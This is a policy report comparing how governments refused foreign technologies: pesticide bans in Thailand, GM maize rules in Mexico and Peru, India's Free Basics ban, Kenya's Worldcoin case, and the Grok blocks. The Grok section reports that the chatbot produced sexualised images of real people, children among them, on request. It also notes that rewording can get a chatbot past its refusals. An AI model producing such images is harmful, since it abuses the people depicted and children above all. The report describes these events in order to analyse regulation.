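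On 27 November, four days before the ban was due to start, the committee decided to keep glyphosate legal with restrictions and postpone the bans on paraquat and chlorpyrifos to 1 June 2020. It cited the effect on foreign trade, farmers and the food and feed industries. A government spokeswoman denied any foreign influence, and Tanakasempipat could not determine whether the lobbying had worked. The US Soybean Export Council seems to have thought it had, since one of its directors wrote in April 2020 that she was not sure of "the same success" with paraquat as with glyphosate.

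### Why glyphosate escaped

| Decision | Paraquat | Chlorpyrifos | Glyphosate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry's advice, April 2017 | Ban | Ban | Restrict |
| Committee, May 2018 | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Committee, 22 October 2019 | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Committee, 27 November 2019 | Ban | Ban | Restrict |

The final decision matches what the health ministry had recommended two and a half years earlier, so toxicity must partly explain it. Paraquat has no antidote. A Bangkok poisons centre recorded 4,223 paraquat patients between 2010 and 2016, of whom 1,950 died, according to BIOTHAI's *paraquat ban completed in Thailand*. Chlorpyrifos can harm the developing brain. The main charge against glyphosate was that the WHO's cancer agency had called it "probably carcinogenic", a classification that regulators in the United States and elsewhere disagreed with.

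But toxicity can't explain why the committee changed its mind about glyphosate in five weeks, since nobody had made a major discovery about the chemical in that time. Toxicity better explains why the other two chemicals stayed on the list.

Thai farmers also protested, mainly because they had no equally cheap alternative. In a 15-day online consultation in November, 75% of 48,789 respondents opposed the ban. The result doesn't show what most Thais thought, because people chose whether to take part. It also doesn't explain why the committee spared only one chemical, because respondents were answering about all three.

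The feed industry's objection applied most strongly to glyphosate. On 12 November the Thai Feed Mill Association warned that mills would have to stop work because their soya came from countries that used glyphosate. It put the damage at more than 300 billion baht a year, about $10 billion. Poultry, pig and cattle farmers sent a similar letter. The estimate is almost certainly too high, since it assumes that the government would let the mills close rather than change the rule. But the supply problem was real, and the complaints came from Thai businesses that employed Thai voters.

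These protests had some connection to the foreign lobbying. In September Bayer had told American officials that it was "educating farmer groups, plantations and business partners" so that they could voice their concerns. Partners of the US government in Thailand translated the industry letters and passed them to the embassy, and one trade official in Washington was "heartened" to read them. But feed mills were about to lose their soya, so they needed little encouragement to protest.

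Another theory is that the United States punished Thailand through tariffs. On 25 October 2019, three days after the committee's vote, it announced it would suspend tariff preferences on about $1.3 billion of Thai goods. AgriBusiness Global's *Thailand’s U-turn on Agrochemical Ban Shows U.S. Hitting Where it Hurts* presents the suspension as a response to the ban and as the reason Thailand backed down.

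The official reason was workers' rights, and the evidence mostly supports it. An American union federation had filed its petition in 2013. A briefing paper that Yu circulated in early September 2019, weeks before the vote, shows that the labour review was well under way, as was another about access for American pork. It said the United States would "not hesitate" to remove preferences. The suspension took effect in April 2020, five months after Thailand had spared glyphosate, so if it was meant as a punishment for the ban, giving way did not prevent it. Thai ministers may still have seen a connection, because the suspension was announced while they were wondering what other consequences the ban might have.

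Trade pressure is therefore the best explanation for the reversal on glyphosate, but it seems to have worked mainly through Thai importers. McKinney's letter failed when it was almost the only warning about soya. The committee changed its position after feed mills and livestock farmers had made the same argument. American officials drew a similar lesson. In May 2020 the US embassy's agricultural counsellor, Russ Nicely, suggested that American officials "let the Thai industry forces advance the issue", according to *FAS response to bans on chlorpyrifos and paraquat* (Prado and Anderson, 2020).

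Thailand could instead have banned glyphosate on its own farms and changed the food rule so that imported soya could still contain residues. That would have met the exporters' main demand, though not Bayer's. But Thai farmers were already asking why they should compete with farmers in countries that allowed chemicals they could not use, and they wanted the government to ban imports from those countries too.

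Vietnam did separate its pesticide ban from the question of crop imports. It announced a ban on glyphosate in April 2019, and Bayer's lobbyist reported that Vietnamese officials had privately assured traders that the ban would not disrupt crop imports. The US agriculture secretary still objected, but the ban took full effect in 2021.

### The same rule, without the same result

The zero-residue rule also applied to paraquat and chlorpyrifos, which allows a second test of the trade explanation. American soya exporters called the paraquat ban "a rather significant problem". On 13 May 2020 a Thai food safety subcommittee rejected the industry's request to keep the Codex limits for both chemicals. The bans began on 1 June, and Thailand kept them after the United States and Brazil each protested. Soya and wheat exports worth more than $1 billion a year were at risk, according to KFF's *U.S., Brazil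 Lodge Protests Over Thailand’s Pesticide Ban*.

So a threat to trade alone was not enough. One likely reason is that exporters could comply with these bans. American officials and companies discussed certificates stating that a cargo contained no detectable residue, and Nicely thought these might solve the problem. Certifying this would have been much harder for glyphosate, which farmers spray directly onto growing soya. The embassy had also become cautious. Nicely saw "little to be gained" from further intervention by the ambassador because the issue was so politicised.

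Paraquat also had fewer powerful backers. Bayer had told the US government that its interest was glyphosate, and that comparing the three chemicals was not "apples to apples". Paraquat's main importer, Syngenta, was a Swiss company with a Chinese state owner. The differences in toxicity, residues and who sold the chemicals all favoured glyphosate.

### The Thai bans in 2026

Both bans still stand. The Supreme Administrative Court rejected the first challenge, a petition 1,091 growers filed before the bans began, because the decision had not yet harmed anyone, according to the Bangkok Post's *top court rejects petition to revoke chemicals ban*. Manitoba Co-operator's *Thailand’s ban on two ag chemicals troubles farmers, industries* reports that a farmers' group tried again as the ban took effect. Syngenta also brought two cases, and the Central Administrative Court decided both on 31 July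 2026.

The court upheld the ban. It held that the government did not have to follow the majority in the online consultation and could act before the science was conclusive. The judges also thought restrictions would not have been enough, partly because people could still have used the chemicals for suicide.

But the agriculture department had ordered importers to collect and burn the leftover stock at their own expense, and the court ruled that it had no power to do so. The department must pay Syngenta 116,984,000 baht (about $3.8 million) plus interest, according to Thairath Online's *Central Administrative Court Rules Parquat Ban Legal but Revokes Order for Destruction* (2026). Either side can appeal.

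BIOTHAI, a campaign group that joined the case to support the ban, worries that officials will now hesitate to ban anything else. The bill could have been much larger, since the department estimated in April 2020 that disposing of all the remaining paraquat and chlorpyrifos would cost 1.1 billion baht, roughly $35 million. A government that bans a product already in shops and on farms should decide in advance who will pay to destroy it.

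The pesticide-testing network Thai-PAN says contamination with the two chemicals has fallen significantly. But food is not much safer overall. In Thai-PAN's tests at the end of 2024, 68% of fruit and vegetable samples exceeded the legal limit for at least one pesticide. Glyphosate imports have been rising again.

No one has properly measured what the bans cost farmers. In 2019 the pesticide trade estimated that substitutes for paraquat and glyphosate would cost at least 20 billion baht ($667 million) a year, but that figure includes glyphosate, which stayed legal. One sugarcane grower who had been injured by paraquat told Dialogue Earth that he gave up weedkillers for three years, then went back to them because he could hardly find anyone to weed by hand.

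### Mexico's two decrees

Mexico's dispute over maize went to a formal trade panel. On 31 December 2020, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador decreed that Mexico would phase out both glyphosate and GM maize for human consumption by the end of January 2024. It was unclear whether the decree covered animal feed, which accounts for most of the maize Mexico buys from the United States.

Bayer and American officials soon pressed Mexico to drop its planned glyphosate ban, at first with no visible effect, as Gillam reported in *Revealed: Monsanto owner and US officials pressured Mexico to drop glyphosate ban*. But in March 2024, days before a revised deadline, the government postponed the ban because it had found no adequate substitute.

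The second decree, of 13 February 2023, replaced the first and was less restrictive for trade because it set no date for replacing GM maize in feed. Its immediate ban on GM maize in tortillas affected few imports, since Mexico grows nearly all the white maize used in tortillas. American exporters mostly sell yellow maize for livestock, so the open-ended plan to replace GM feed threatened them more.

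The United States requested talks in March 2023, and in August it asked for a panel under the USMCA, its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Canada joined in support. The United States won seven claims on 20 December 2024, six under the treaty's chapter on health measures for food, animals and plants, and one under its general rule against import bans.

### What the panel required

The treaty lets each country choose its own level of protection. But a country that restricts food on health grounds must base the restriction on recognised international standards, such as those of Codex, or on a risk assessment. It must also use relevant scientific evidence and restrict trade no more than its chosen level of protection requires.

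A risk assessment must identify the possible harm, estimate how likely it is in the circumstances, and connect these findings to the particular measure. Mexico argued that its people eat far more maize than Americans do, and in a less processed form. Zambians had made a similar argument in 2002. The panel did not dismiss the question, but it found that Mexico had not done the assessment needed to answer it. Mexico's position was even weaker because its own health regulator had already authorised dozens of types of GM maize as food.

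The treaty allows a government to take provisional precautions when the evidence is insufficient, but it must then look for the missing information and complete a risk assessment within a reasonable time. This is a stricter standard of precaution than the one in the Philippine golden rice ruling.

Mexico could also point out that American maize shipments were at record levels and that it had not begun replacing GM feed, but the decree still failed. The chapter on health measures covers any measure that "may" affect trade, directly or indirectly, so the United States did not have to show that it had lost a sale. The rule against import bans doesn't require proof of lost sales either. It protects the chance to compete, so exporters can complain before a ban has damaged their business.

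Mexico's other defence was that it was protecting native maize and the indigenous communities that grow it. The panel accepted that Mexico was acting in good faith on genuine concerns, but found that the treaty's exceptions did not cover these measures. The tortilla ban was also badly designed for this purpose. Native varieties are at risk when someone plants a GM kernel or pollen blows in from a GM field, and keeping GM flour out of tortillas does not stop a farmer from sowing imported feed maize.

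### Did the ruling change Mexico's mind?

The treaty gave the two governments 45 days to settle the matter, after which the United States could have suspended trade benefits of equivalent value. President Claudia Sheinbaum disagreed with the ruling but said Mexico would respect it. On 5 February 2025, the Mexican government declared that the disputed parts of the decree were no longer in effect.

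In those weeks Mexico also faced a much bigger threat, a 25% tariff on everything it exported to the United States. Donald Trump had said in November 2024 that he would impose the tariff, and he signed the order on 1 February. He paused it two days later, and Mexico withdrew the maize rules while tariff negotiations were under way. The United States buys more than four-fifths of Mexico's exports, so it would have been very risky to keep defending a rule that a panel had condemned during those negotiations.

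Sheinbaum's promise in December suggests that the ruling would have been enough by itself. But she made it after Trump's first threat, so the effects of trade law and plain pressure can't be fully separated. Mexico at least knew from the ruling exactly which provisions it had to withdraw, whereas a government that gives in to a tariff threat can't be sure that more demands won't follow.

### Why Mexico could still ban planting

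The constitutional amendment of March 2025 says that maize grown in Mexico must be free of transgenic modification. Sheinbaum had announced this plan as soon as Mexico lost the case. The United States had challenged only the tortilla ban and the instruction to replace GM maize in food and feed, so the panel had not ruled on cultivation and the amendment did not defy it.

Exporters also had little to lose from the amendment. A federal judge had suspended permits to plant GM maize in September 2013, after 53 people and 20 organisations brought a collective lawsuit, and the Supreme Court upheld the suspension in October 2021. By 2025 seed companies had gone more than 11 years without a commercial market in Mexico, so the amendment mainly ended their hope of future sales. It also gave the campaign firmer legal protection than an interim order.

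A seed-exporting country could also challenge the planting ban under trade law. Because the ban keeps out foreign seed, the country could argue that it affects trade and needs a risk assessment. Mexico would have a stronger defence than it had for its ban on GM maize in tortillas, because the spread of genes into native maize is a recognised environmental issue and a planting ban addresses it directly. No panel has ruled on that defence.

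The amendment also requires any other use of GM maize to be evaluated to ensure that it poses no threat to biosafety, health or Mexico's "biocultural heritage". A future government could use that clause to restrict imports again, and doing the risk assessment first would meet the panel's main objection.

The United States can also raise the issue without another lawsuit, because the three countries must review the treaty together, starting in July 2026. At that review, each country says whether it wants to extend the treaty for 16 years. If any of them declines, they hold a review every year, and the treaty expires in 2036 unless they agree to extend it. During these reviews, the United States could ask Mexico to weaken the planting ban in return for something unrelated to maize.

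### Sales across the border and use inside it

| Measure | What it threatened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand, glyphosate, 2019 | Soya and wheat imports, as well as glyphosate sales | Dropped before it began |
| Thailand, paraquat and chlorpyrifos, 2020 | Soya and wheat imports, but exporters could probably comply | In force |
| Vietnam, glyphosate, 2019 | Glyphosate sales | In force from 2021 |
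| Mexico, GM maize in food and feed, 2023 | $5.6 billion a year of maize imports | Withdrawn after the ruling |
| Mexico, planting GM maize, 2025 | Possible future seed sales | In force |
| Peru, planting GM crops, 2011 | Possible future seed sales | Extended to 2035 |

Supplier countries have defended their exports to a country more successfully than the use of their technology inside it. When existing trade is threatened, exporters such as grain companies and farmers can call their members of Congress, and their customers in the importing country will complain to their own government. A seed company that has never sold anything in Peru has no trade there to defend and no customers to complain on its behalf.

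Peru's trade agreement with the United States came into force in February 2009. In December 2011 Peru banned the import and planting of GM seed for ten years, and in January 2021 it extended the moratorium to the end of 2035. American trade officials have complained about the moratorium, but the United States has not brought a case.

The exceptions in the law explain much of this. Peru still lets in GM grain for food, feed and processing, and its poultry farmers depend on imported maize and soya. The moratorium therefore did not restrict the valuable grain trade, and neither did Mexico's planting ban 14 years later. Peru is a good example of how to keep a GM crop out of the fields under an American trade treaty, but it does not show that a country can shut out American grain.

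India comes closer to an exception. Since March 2021 it has required importers of 24 food crops to certify that they are not GM, and it kept the rule for years despite American objections. But India bought little American grain when it made the rule, so exporters were complaining about a market they hoped to enter. Kenya was also a small market for American maize, which a 50% tariff already discouraged before the courts stopped GM imports.

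A large economy can also lose a trade case and accept the retaliatory tariffs. The European Union has barred beef from hormone-treated cattle since 1989. It lost at the WTO in 1998, and the next year the United States and Canada imposed punitive tariffs, worth $116.8 million a year in the American case. The EU kept its ban and later settled the dispute by letting in more hormone-free beef. The sum was small for an economy of that size. Thailand or Mexico would have found it much harder to absorb a penalty proportional to the trade their restrictions threatened.

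The EU's settlement also suggests that a smaller country could offer the exporter another product to sell. Mexico might have paid American farmers a premium for non-GM maize, as Japan did for Brazilian soya. That would have raised the price of feed and meat, so Mexican consumers would have paid for the policy directly and might have liked it less.

A campaign's results depend heavily on how the government drafts the measure. A rule against planting or spraying can achieve most of an environmental campaign's aims without restricting imports. A campaign about what people eat has to restrict imports, because its target is the imported food itself. It needs a risk assessment before the decree and must know what local mills and livestock farmers will use instead. Thailand's committee voted in October 2019 without knowing what they would use, and the feed mills gave their answer within three weeks.

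## Refusing a foreign digital service: Free Basics, Worldcoin and Grok

Thai and Mexican officials could test a cargo of soya or maize at the port and turn the ship away. A digital service arrives over a telecoms network from a supplier that may have no office in the country, and it can sign up hundreds of thousands of people before a regulator has heard of it. But it still depends on companies or people in the country, and this gave governments a point of control in all three cases here. Facebook's Free Basics needed Indian mobile carriers, the identity project Worldcoin needed Kenyans to stand in front of a scanner, and the chatbot Grok needed internet providers in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines to carry its traffic.

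### India: free access to part of the internet

Facebook launched Free Basics in India in February 2015 with Reliance Communications, a mobile carrier, and called it Internet.org until September. Subscribers could open a limited set of websites without paying for data, including Facebook and pages on news, health and jobs. They paid the usual price for the rest of the internet. This practice is called zero rating.

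The campaign against Free Basics grew out of a wider dispute. In March 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published a long consultation paper on whether to regulate internet services such as messaging apps. Volunteers, including journalists, lawyers and programmers, set up a website called Save the Internet, which gave visitors ready-made answers to email to the regulator. A comedy group made a popular video about the issue. Within weeks TRAI had received more than a million emails, most of them defending net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all internet traffic alike.

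Some Indian technology companies joined the campaign. Flipkart, then the country's largest online shop, withdrew from a zero-rating scheme run by another carrier, Airtel, after users protested, and several media and travel companies left Internet.org. They had commercial reasons as well as principles, because a start-up outside the free package would have to persuade people to pay for data to reach it while its rivals cost nothing. Many Indian start-ups expected to compete with what Facebook was offering, so a refusal suited them, whereas local feed mills in Thailand had fought the glyphosate ban because they needed imported soya. Most Indian carriers, however, wanted to keep zero rating.

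TRAI opened a second consultation in December 2015, specifically on charging different prices for different content, and asked Reliance to suspend Free Basics in the meantime. Facebook bought newspaper advertisements and prompted its Indian users to send the regulator a message of support. These messages outnumbered those from the volunteers' site, and TRAI complained publicly that Facebook was turning a consultation into an opinion poll. Most of the individual comments did not address TRAI's questions, according to the memorandum attached to its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*. The regulator also heard from 15 carriers, 8 carrier associations and 42 other organisations.

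If TRAI had decided by counting messages, Facebook would probably have won. The volunteers' emails seem to have mattered more in the spring, when they made net neutrality a political issue. That fits Amenta and colleagues' finding that protest has the most influence on the agenda.

### A rule about prices

The rule of 8 February 2016 barred carriers from charging different prices for data depending on its content. It also barred them from signing contracts that had the same effect, which covered Free Basics, although the rule never mentions Facebook. Carriers could still cut prices for emergency services. They could also give away a limited amount of data if people could use it on the whole internet. Packages that customers had already bought could run for up to six months.

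Supporters of zero rating had argued that it would bring poor people online, that some would then pay for full access, and that nobody had shown any harm. Unlike the Sri Lankan doctors, TRAI did not measure harm. It relied partly on existing licences, which promised subscribers unrestricted access to lawful content, and partly on predictions. It predicted that carriers would shape what the internet looked like to most Indians, who were not yet online, and that large companies would get into the free package more easily than small ones.

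TRAI answered the argument about poor people by saying that someone who can't afford data will still be unable to afford it after a free sample. This is only partly convincing. Some people may have had the money but not known what the internet was good for, and TRAI gave no figures on how many users of free packages later paid. It made a better case for acting early, arguing that the consequences might be hard to measure or undo once carriers had built their business on such deals.

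TRAI also considered judging each scheme separately, as the United States and the European Union did in different ways. It rejected this because case-by-case decisions would leave companies unsure what was legal, cost a lot to investigate, and favour whoever could afford the most lawyers. This choice helped the campaign a great deal, because TRAI banned the pricing itself and Facebook could not get around that by adding more free websites. Facebook had already responded to criticism in 2015 by opening its platform to any developer who met its technical conditions, and under a case-by-case system it could have kept adjusting the service and asking again.

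### Why the carriers were the control point

The rule binds only licensed carriers, because TRAI regulates telecoms companies and has no similar power over a website in California. CIS, an Indian research group, explained in a submission to a later consultation on free data that TRAI can't regulate a platform that rewards people for using certain sites if the platform has no agreement with any carrier. Free Basics could not work without such an agreement, because it depended on the carrier not charging for the data.

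TRAI could fine a carrier 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million, which was then about $74,000. Large carriers could have paid that easily. They probably complied because they needed their licences and had to deal with the same regulator on every other price they charged.

Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days. According to the Software Freedom Law Center (2016), a digital rights group that opposed the carriers, they tried to reopen the issue during the later consultation. They failed, and in 2018 the government approved net neutrality rules for carriers' licences.

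The refusal blocked one way of reaching Facebook but did not reduce its use in India, which kept growing. It most hurt people who used the free websites and could not afford any other access. It is hard to say how long they went without. In September 2016 a new carrier, Reliance Jio (separate from Reliance Communications), began offering several months of free data for the whole internet, and its competitors cut their prices sharply. Indians therefore got a much better substitute within seven months, but TRAI had not arranged it. If data had stayed expensive, the rule would have hurt poor people more.

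### Kenya: paying people for iris scans

Worldcoin, now called World, is meant to let people prove online that they are human and not an AI system. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to give them a digital identity. The project belongs to Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, co-founded. In Kenya, it gave each person scanned 25 of its own crypto tokens. These were worth about 7,000 shillings ($54) according to *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* (Mureithi, 2024), or about 8,200 shillings according to *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026).

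The company began scanning Kenyans in 2021. The data protection commissioner's office found out in 2022, when a BuzzFeed journalist asked about it, and told the company to stop three times, once that year and twice in 2023. Mureithi also reports that these orders had so little effect because the commissioner's staff could investigate and issue notices but could not arrest anyone. The commissioner later asked for "data police".

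In June 2022 the commissioner told the company to restrict its processing until either 60 days had passed or it gave a lawful basis for the processing. The company's lawyers wrote 83 days later that their clients would go ahead. A judge later called this "utter defiance", though under the commissioner's wording the restriction might already have expired. The scanning was unlawful either way, because the company still had no valid registration.

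Worldcoin launched worldwide in July 2023, and large crowds queued at a conference centre in Nairobi. Kenya's interior ministry suspended the project on 2 August. By then more than 350,000 Kenyans had signed up, according to *Kenya becomes the first country to suspend Sam Altman’s Worldcoin A.I.-crypto scheme* (Meyer, 2023). The company said it had paused the iris scans out of caution and to reduce crowding, and would use the time to explain its privacy measures to officials.

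Kenya suspended Worldcoin's data collection until state agencies could "certify the absence of any risks to the general public whatsoever", according to The EastAfrican's *Kenya suspends Worldcoin data collection programme amid safety concerns* (2023). No agency could honestly certify that about anything, so officials could treat the condition as unmet for as long as they liked, as Indian officials could with the moratorium on GM aubergine.

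Kenya's suspension of Worldcoin stopped the Orbs but not the app. IAPP's *Parliament orders halt on Worldcoin's Kenya services* reports that Kenyans could still use the company's online services weeks later. In September 2023 a parliamentary committee recommended disabling these too, by blocking the internet addresses of related websites, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Ad Hoc Committee Report on inquiry into Worldcoin activities in Kenya*. It isn't clear whether officials did so. The Orb was the better control point because the app couldn't scan anyone's irises.

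### The judgment of May 2025

Five organisations sued later in August 2023, led by the Katiba Institute, which works on constitutional rights. The scanning had already stopped, so the lawsuit could add only a ruling on whether it had been legal and an order about the data.

In June 2024 the Kenyan police closed their investigation of Worldcoin on the public prosecutor's instructions, and Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, announced that it would soon start signing up Kenyans again, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Worldcoin to resume Kenya operations after police drop investigation*. It had not done so by the time the court ruled on the lawsuit. The lawsuit may have been one reason, though the company had also lost its registration certificates in September 2023.

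On 5 May 2025, Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) that Worldcoin users' consent was invalid and that the company's assessment of the risks to their data was inadequate. The company had argued that people took part voluntarily, that it had explained the project to them, and that it had submitted the required assessment. She found that the tokens put pressure on poor people to agree, that the explanations were vague, and that staff sometimes accepted the terms on a user's behalf. She also found that the company had sent the data abroad without showing that it met the legal conditions for doing so.

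She also found that nobody had applied for the official approval that Kenya requires before communications equipment is imported or used. Customs officers could therefore in principle have acted earlier by stopping the Orbs at the border, as Sri Lanka's stopped pesticides. But they would have had to know what the devices were, and the communications regulator told the court that it had known nothing about the project.

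The judge ordered the company to erase the biometric data within seven days, under the data commissioner's supervision. She also prohibited further collection, but only if the company lacked a proper risk assessment or bought people's consent with tokens. Worldcoin can therefore return if it meets these conditions, though it might attract far fewer people without the payment, which was a large part of why they had queued.

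### Did the company delete the data?

Tools for Humanity told the government in an affidavit that it had deleted the data in 2023. Members of parliament wanted proof and asked who would verify the deletion, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan MPs want proof of biometric data deletion claim by World*. The commissioner's office carried out a compliance audit and confirmed on 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, that the company had deleted all the data, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026).

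That is better evidence than an affidavit from the company, but Dawan Africa (2026) points out that there has been little independent public verification. An auditor can search the computers a company discloses, but it is much harder to rule out a copy elsewhere. Finding no data in 2026 also doesn't show when the company deleted them. If it really did so in 2023, the court's order came too late to change anything, like the Philippine ban on aubergine trials that had already finished. Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion and credited the commissioner with ensuring full compliance.

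Techweez's opinion piece *The Worldcoin Autopsy* (2026) calls the affair a failure because the company scanned 350,000 people before the state intervened effectively. It blames officials for working separately. The data commissioner could not seize equipment, the interior ministry saw the matter as a technology problem, and the technology ministry did not want to discourage innovation. This criticism is fair for the first two years, but the scanning stopped once the interior ministry acted, and the company had not resumed it as of January 2026.

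Worldcoin continues outside Kenya, but it has fallen well short of its goal of scanning a billion people and reportedly laid off staff in June 2026 (Gil, 2026, *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup*). In October it began selling businesses a way to check that people on Zoom calls are human, and offered to put Orbs in their offices (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*).

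The company has told Kenya it is interested in returning under a revised framework. If it returned through employers, it could stop offering tokens and still put people under pressure to consent. The judge said consent must be free of coercion, which would give grounds for another lawsuit, but the order mentions only inducement by cryptocurrency.

### Grok: three blocks in a week

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network, X. In the summer of 2025 xAI added an image generator with a mode for adult content. By January 2026 users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it was producing the pictures.

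Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). The Philippines blocked it on 16 January. The public was angry in many countries, but officials imposed these blocks without long campaigns like those in India or Kenya.

Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X about the problem. It blocked Grok because X still relied on users to report bad images instead of preventing Grok from making them, according to MLex's *Malaysian regulator restricts X's Grok AI after safeguards deemed inadequate* (2026). Malaysia's news agency, Bernama (2026), reported that the block would stay until there were effective safeguards, particularly for women and children.

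All three South-East Asian governments could move quickly because they already had the legal powers and the practice. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, points out that they had previously blocked or restricted websites over pornography, gambling and illegal sales. Trajano doubts that religious conservatism explains the blocks, since other conservative countries had the same problem and did less. Kenya's data commissioner, by contrast, spent more than a year telling Worldcoin to stop. The main difference seems to have been that the South-East Asian regulators could cut off access without the company's cooperation.

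The blocks were incomplete, as network blocks usually are.

### What X promised

| Country | Block | Promise | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 16–21 January (5 days) | A version for the local market with no pornographic content | Officials said they had checked the safeguards |
| Malaysia | 11–23 January (12 days) | Additional preventive and safety measures | X confirmed them; the regulator promised to keep watching |
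| Indonesia | 10 January–1 February (22 days) | Technical safeguards, limits on risky features, stricter policies and a procedure for incidents | Continuing supervision, with another suspension possible |

xAI's promise to the Philippines was the most specific. It offered "total exclusion of pornographic content, particularly child sexual abuse material", according to AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). A Philippine cybercrime official said that his agency had looked at xAI's new safeguards and was satisfied with them, as reported in ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). He did not say how many requests his staff had tried or how often Grok had refused.

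Malaysia's regulator met representatives of X on 21 January and lifted the block two days later. It acted after the platform confirmed that the measures were in place, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026). Officials may have taken the company's word for it, or they may also have run tests and not mentioned them.

Indonesia got its commitment in writing. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) lists the measures given in the table, which are quite general. "Stronger technical safeguards" could mean almost anything, and the reported terms don't specify what failure rate would count as a breach. But Indonesia's ministry kept the power to act again. Alexander Sabar, a ministry official, called the commitment "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process", according to Marketech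 APAC (2026). It isn't clear whether any of the three governments has tested Grok since, or what any tests found.

### Who made X give way?

X had started to restrict Grok before any country had blocked it for more than a day or two. In the week before 12 January, after a global backlash, X limited image generation and editing to paying users, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The European Union, Britain, India and France were all looking into the problem at that point. Critics said the restriction did not fully solve it, since anyone could still pay for access.

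Countries that didn't block Grok got concessions too. On 11 January Indian government sources said that X had accepted its mistake and would comply with Indian law, according to LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). This is only the government's account. Singapore also talked to X, and its regulator reported later in January that the platform had stopped Grok from producing the kind of images that had led other countries to block it, according to Singapore Law Watch. So X was probably changing the product for everyone, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines would have got at least some of the improvement without doing anything.

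European pressure probably mattered more to X's finances. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the Commission opened its formal investigation only on 26 January, after the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The threat of an investigation could still have influenced X, because European officials had been criticising Grok for weeks.

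The blocks do seem to have drawn X's attention to these countries. Within three weeks, X sent people to meet the Malaysian regulator, gave Indonesia a written commitment and offered the Philippines a local version. The blocks may also have added to the pressure elsewhere, since a government can more easily consider a ban after another has imposed one. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said governments were losing patience with a "release-first, fix-later approach" and could use access to a tool as leverage.

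The Grok blocks were a modest win for the governments that imposed them, assuming the safeguards worked. The governments said from the start that they would restore access once they got safeguards, so the short duration doesn't count against them. The blocks sped up a change that was already happening and added local promises to it. Italy had done something similar in 2023, when its data protection authority suspended ChatGPT over privacy and OpenAI made changes within weeks. Indonesia's block lasted 22 days, which fell short for anyone who wanted Grok out of the country altogether.

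### When the supplier can change the product overnight

| | Free Basics | Worldcoin | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did supply stop? | Yes, within days of the rule | Yes, after 350,000 sign-ups | Mostly, for 5 to 22 days |
| Did the decision last? | Almost 11 years | Almost 2½ years by January 2026 | The blocks ended; the conditions remain |
| Did use fall? | Free Basics ended, but Facebook grew | New scans stopped | Unknown for the images that caused the blocks |
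| Who paid? | Users of the free sites, and carriers | People who wanted the tokens, and the company | Ordinary users, briefly |

The maker of a physical product can offer its opponents few concessions. Westinghouse could add safety equipment to the Bataan reactor but could not move it away from a volcano. Syngenta could not make paraquat less poisonous to keep its Thai customers. xAI, by contrast, could change what Grok would draw remotely, and for one country at a time.

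This makes it easy for a supplier to concede, which helps a government that wants the product changed. The supplier has less reason to fight in court or leave the market, and people go without the service for days instead of years. But the company can also easily reverse the concession by relaxing its filters when attention moves elsewhere, or a routine update can weaken them by accident.

Compliance is also harder to check for a chatbot than for a pesticide. The Thai-PAN network can buy vegetables at a market and send them to a laboratory, and if the sample contains paraquat, that result will still be true next month. But the version of Grok that Philippine officials approved on 21 January may not have been the version people were using by February. A chatbot can also refuse a request and then comply when someone words it differently, so a few refusals prove little. If the company makes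 a special version for the Philippines, a test in Manila doesn't show how Grok behaves in Jakarta.

Campaigners can't easily do this checking themselves, because in many countries it is a crime to make sexual images of children, even to show that a chatbot will produce them. Officials would need legal authority to run the tests, and to use ordinary accounts so that the company couldn't treat them differently. They would also need to repeat the same requests after each update and publish how often the safeguards failed.

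India avoided most of these problems because its rule was about prices. Any subscriber can see whether a carrier charges less for one website than for another, and a competitor left out of the free package has a strong reason to complain. Violations were also easy to see in Kenya while the government was stopping Worldcoin's Orbs, since people notice a queue at a conference centre. They became harder to see when the dispute turned to deleting data.

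A campaign can sometimes choose what to demand. If it asks a government to ban something users can see, such as a price, a payment or an app feature, outsiders can help enforce the ban. A demand for "effective safeguards" is easier for the supplier to accept, but the government then needs staff who can test the product for as long as people use it.

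## Which levers work on which form of AI

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could block Grok because it was a hosted AI service that reached users through local internet providers. AI also arrives as data centres, open-weight models and software inside other products, and a lever that works on one form may be useless on another. The table rates how much each lever can help a campaign. The ratings are judgements based mostly on evidence from older technologies, because few countries have yet tried to refuse AI.

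| Lever | Data centre | Hosted AI service | Open-weight model | AI built into products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Strong: a new government can refuse land, power or permits | Moderate: it can order a block, but many voters use the service | Weak: it can't recall copies | Moderate: it controls what the state buys |
| Evidence of harm | Strong: engineers can estimate water and power use before construction | Moderate: a specific fault can prompt a block, but the product keeps changing | Weak: there may be no supplier to give orders to | Moderate: regulators check cars and medical devices, but may not know there is AI inside |
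| Court | Strong: a judge can suspend a permit before anyone builds | Moderate: a judge can bind a company with staff or partners in the country | Weak: a judge can punish users but can't stop copying | Moderate: a judge can halt a public contract |
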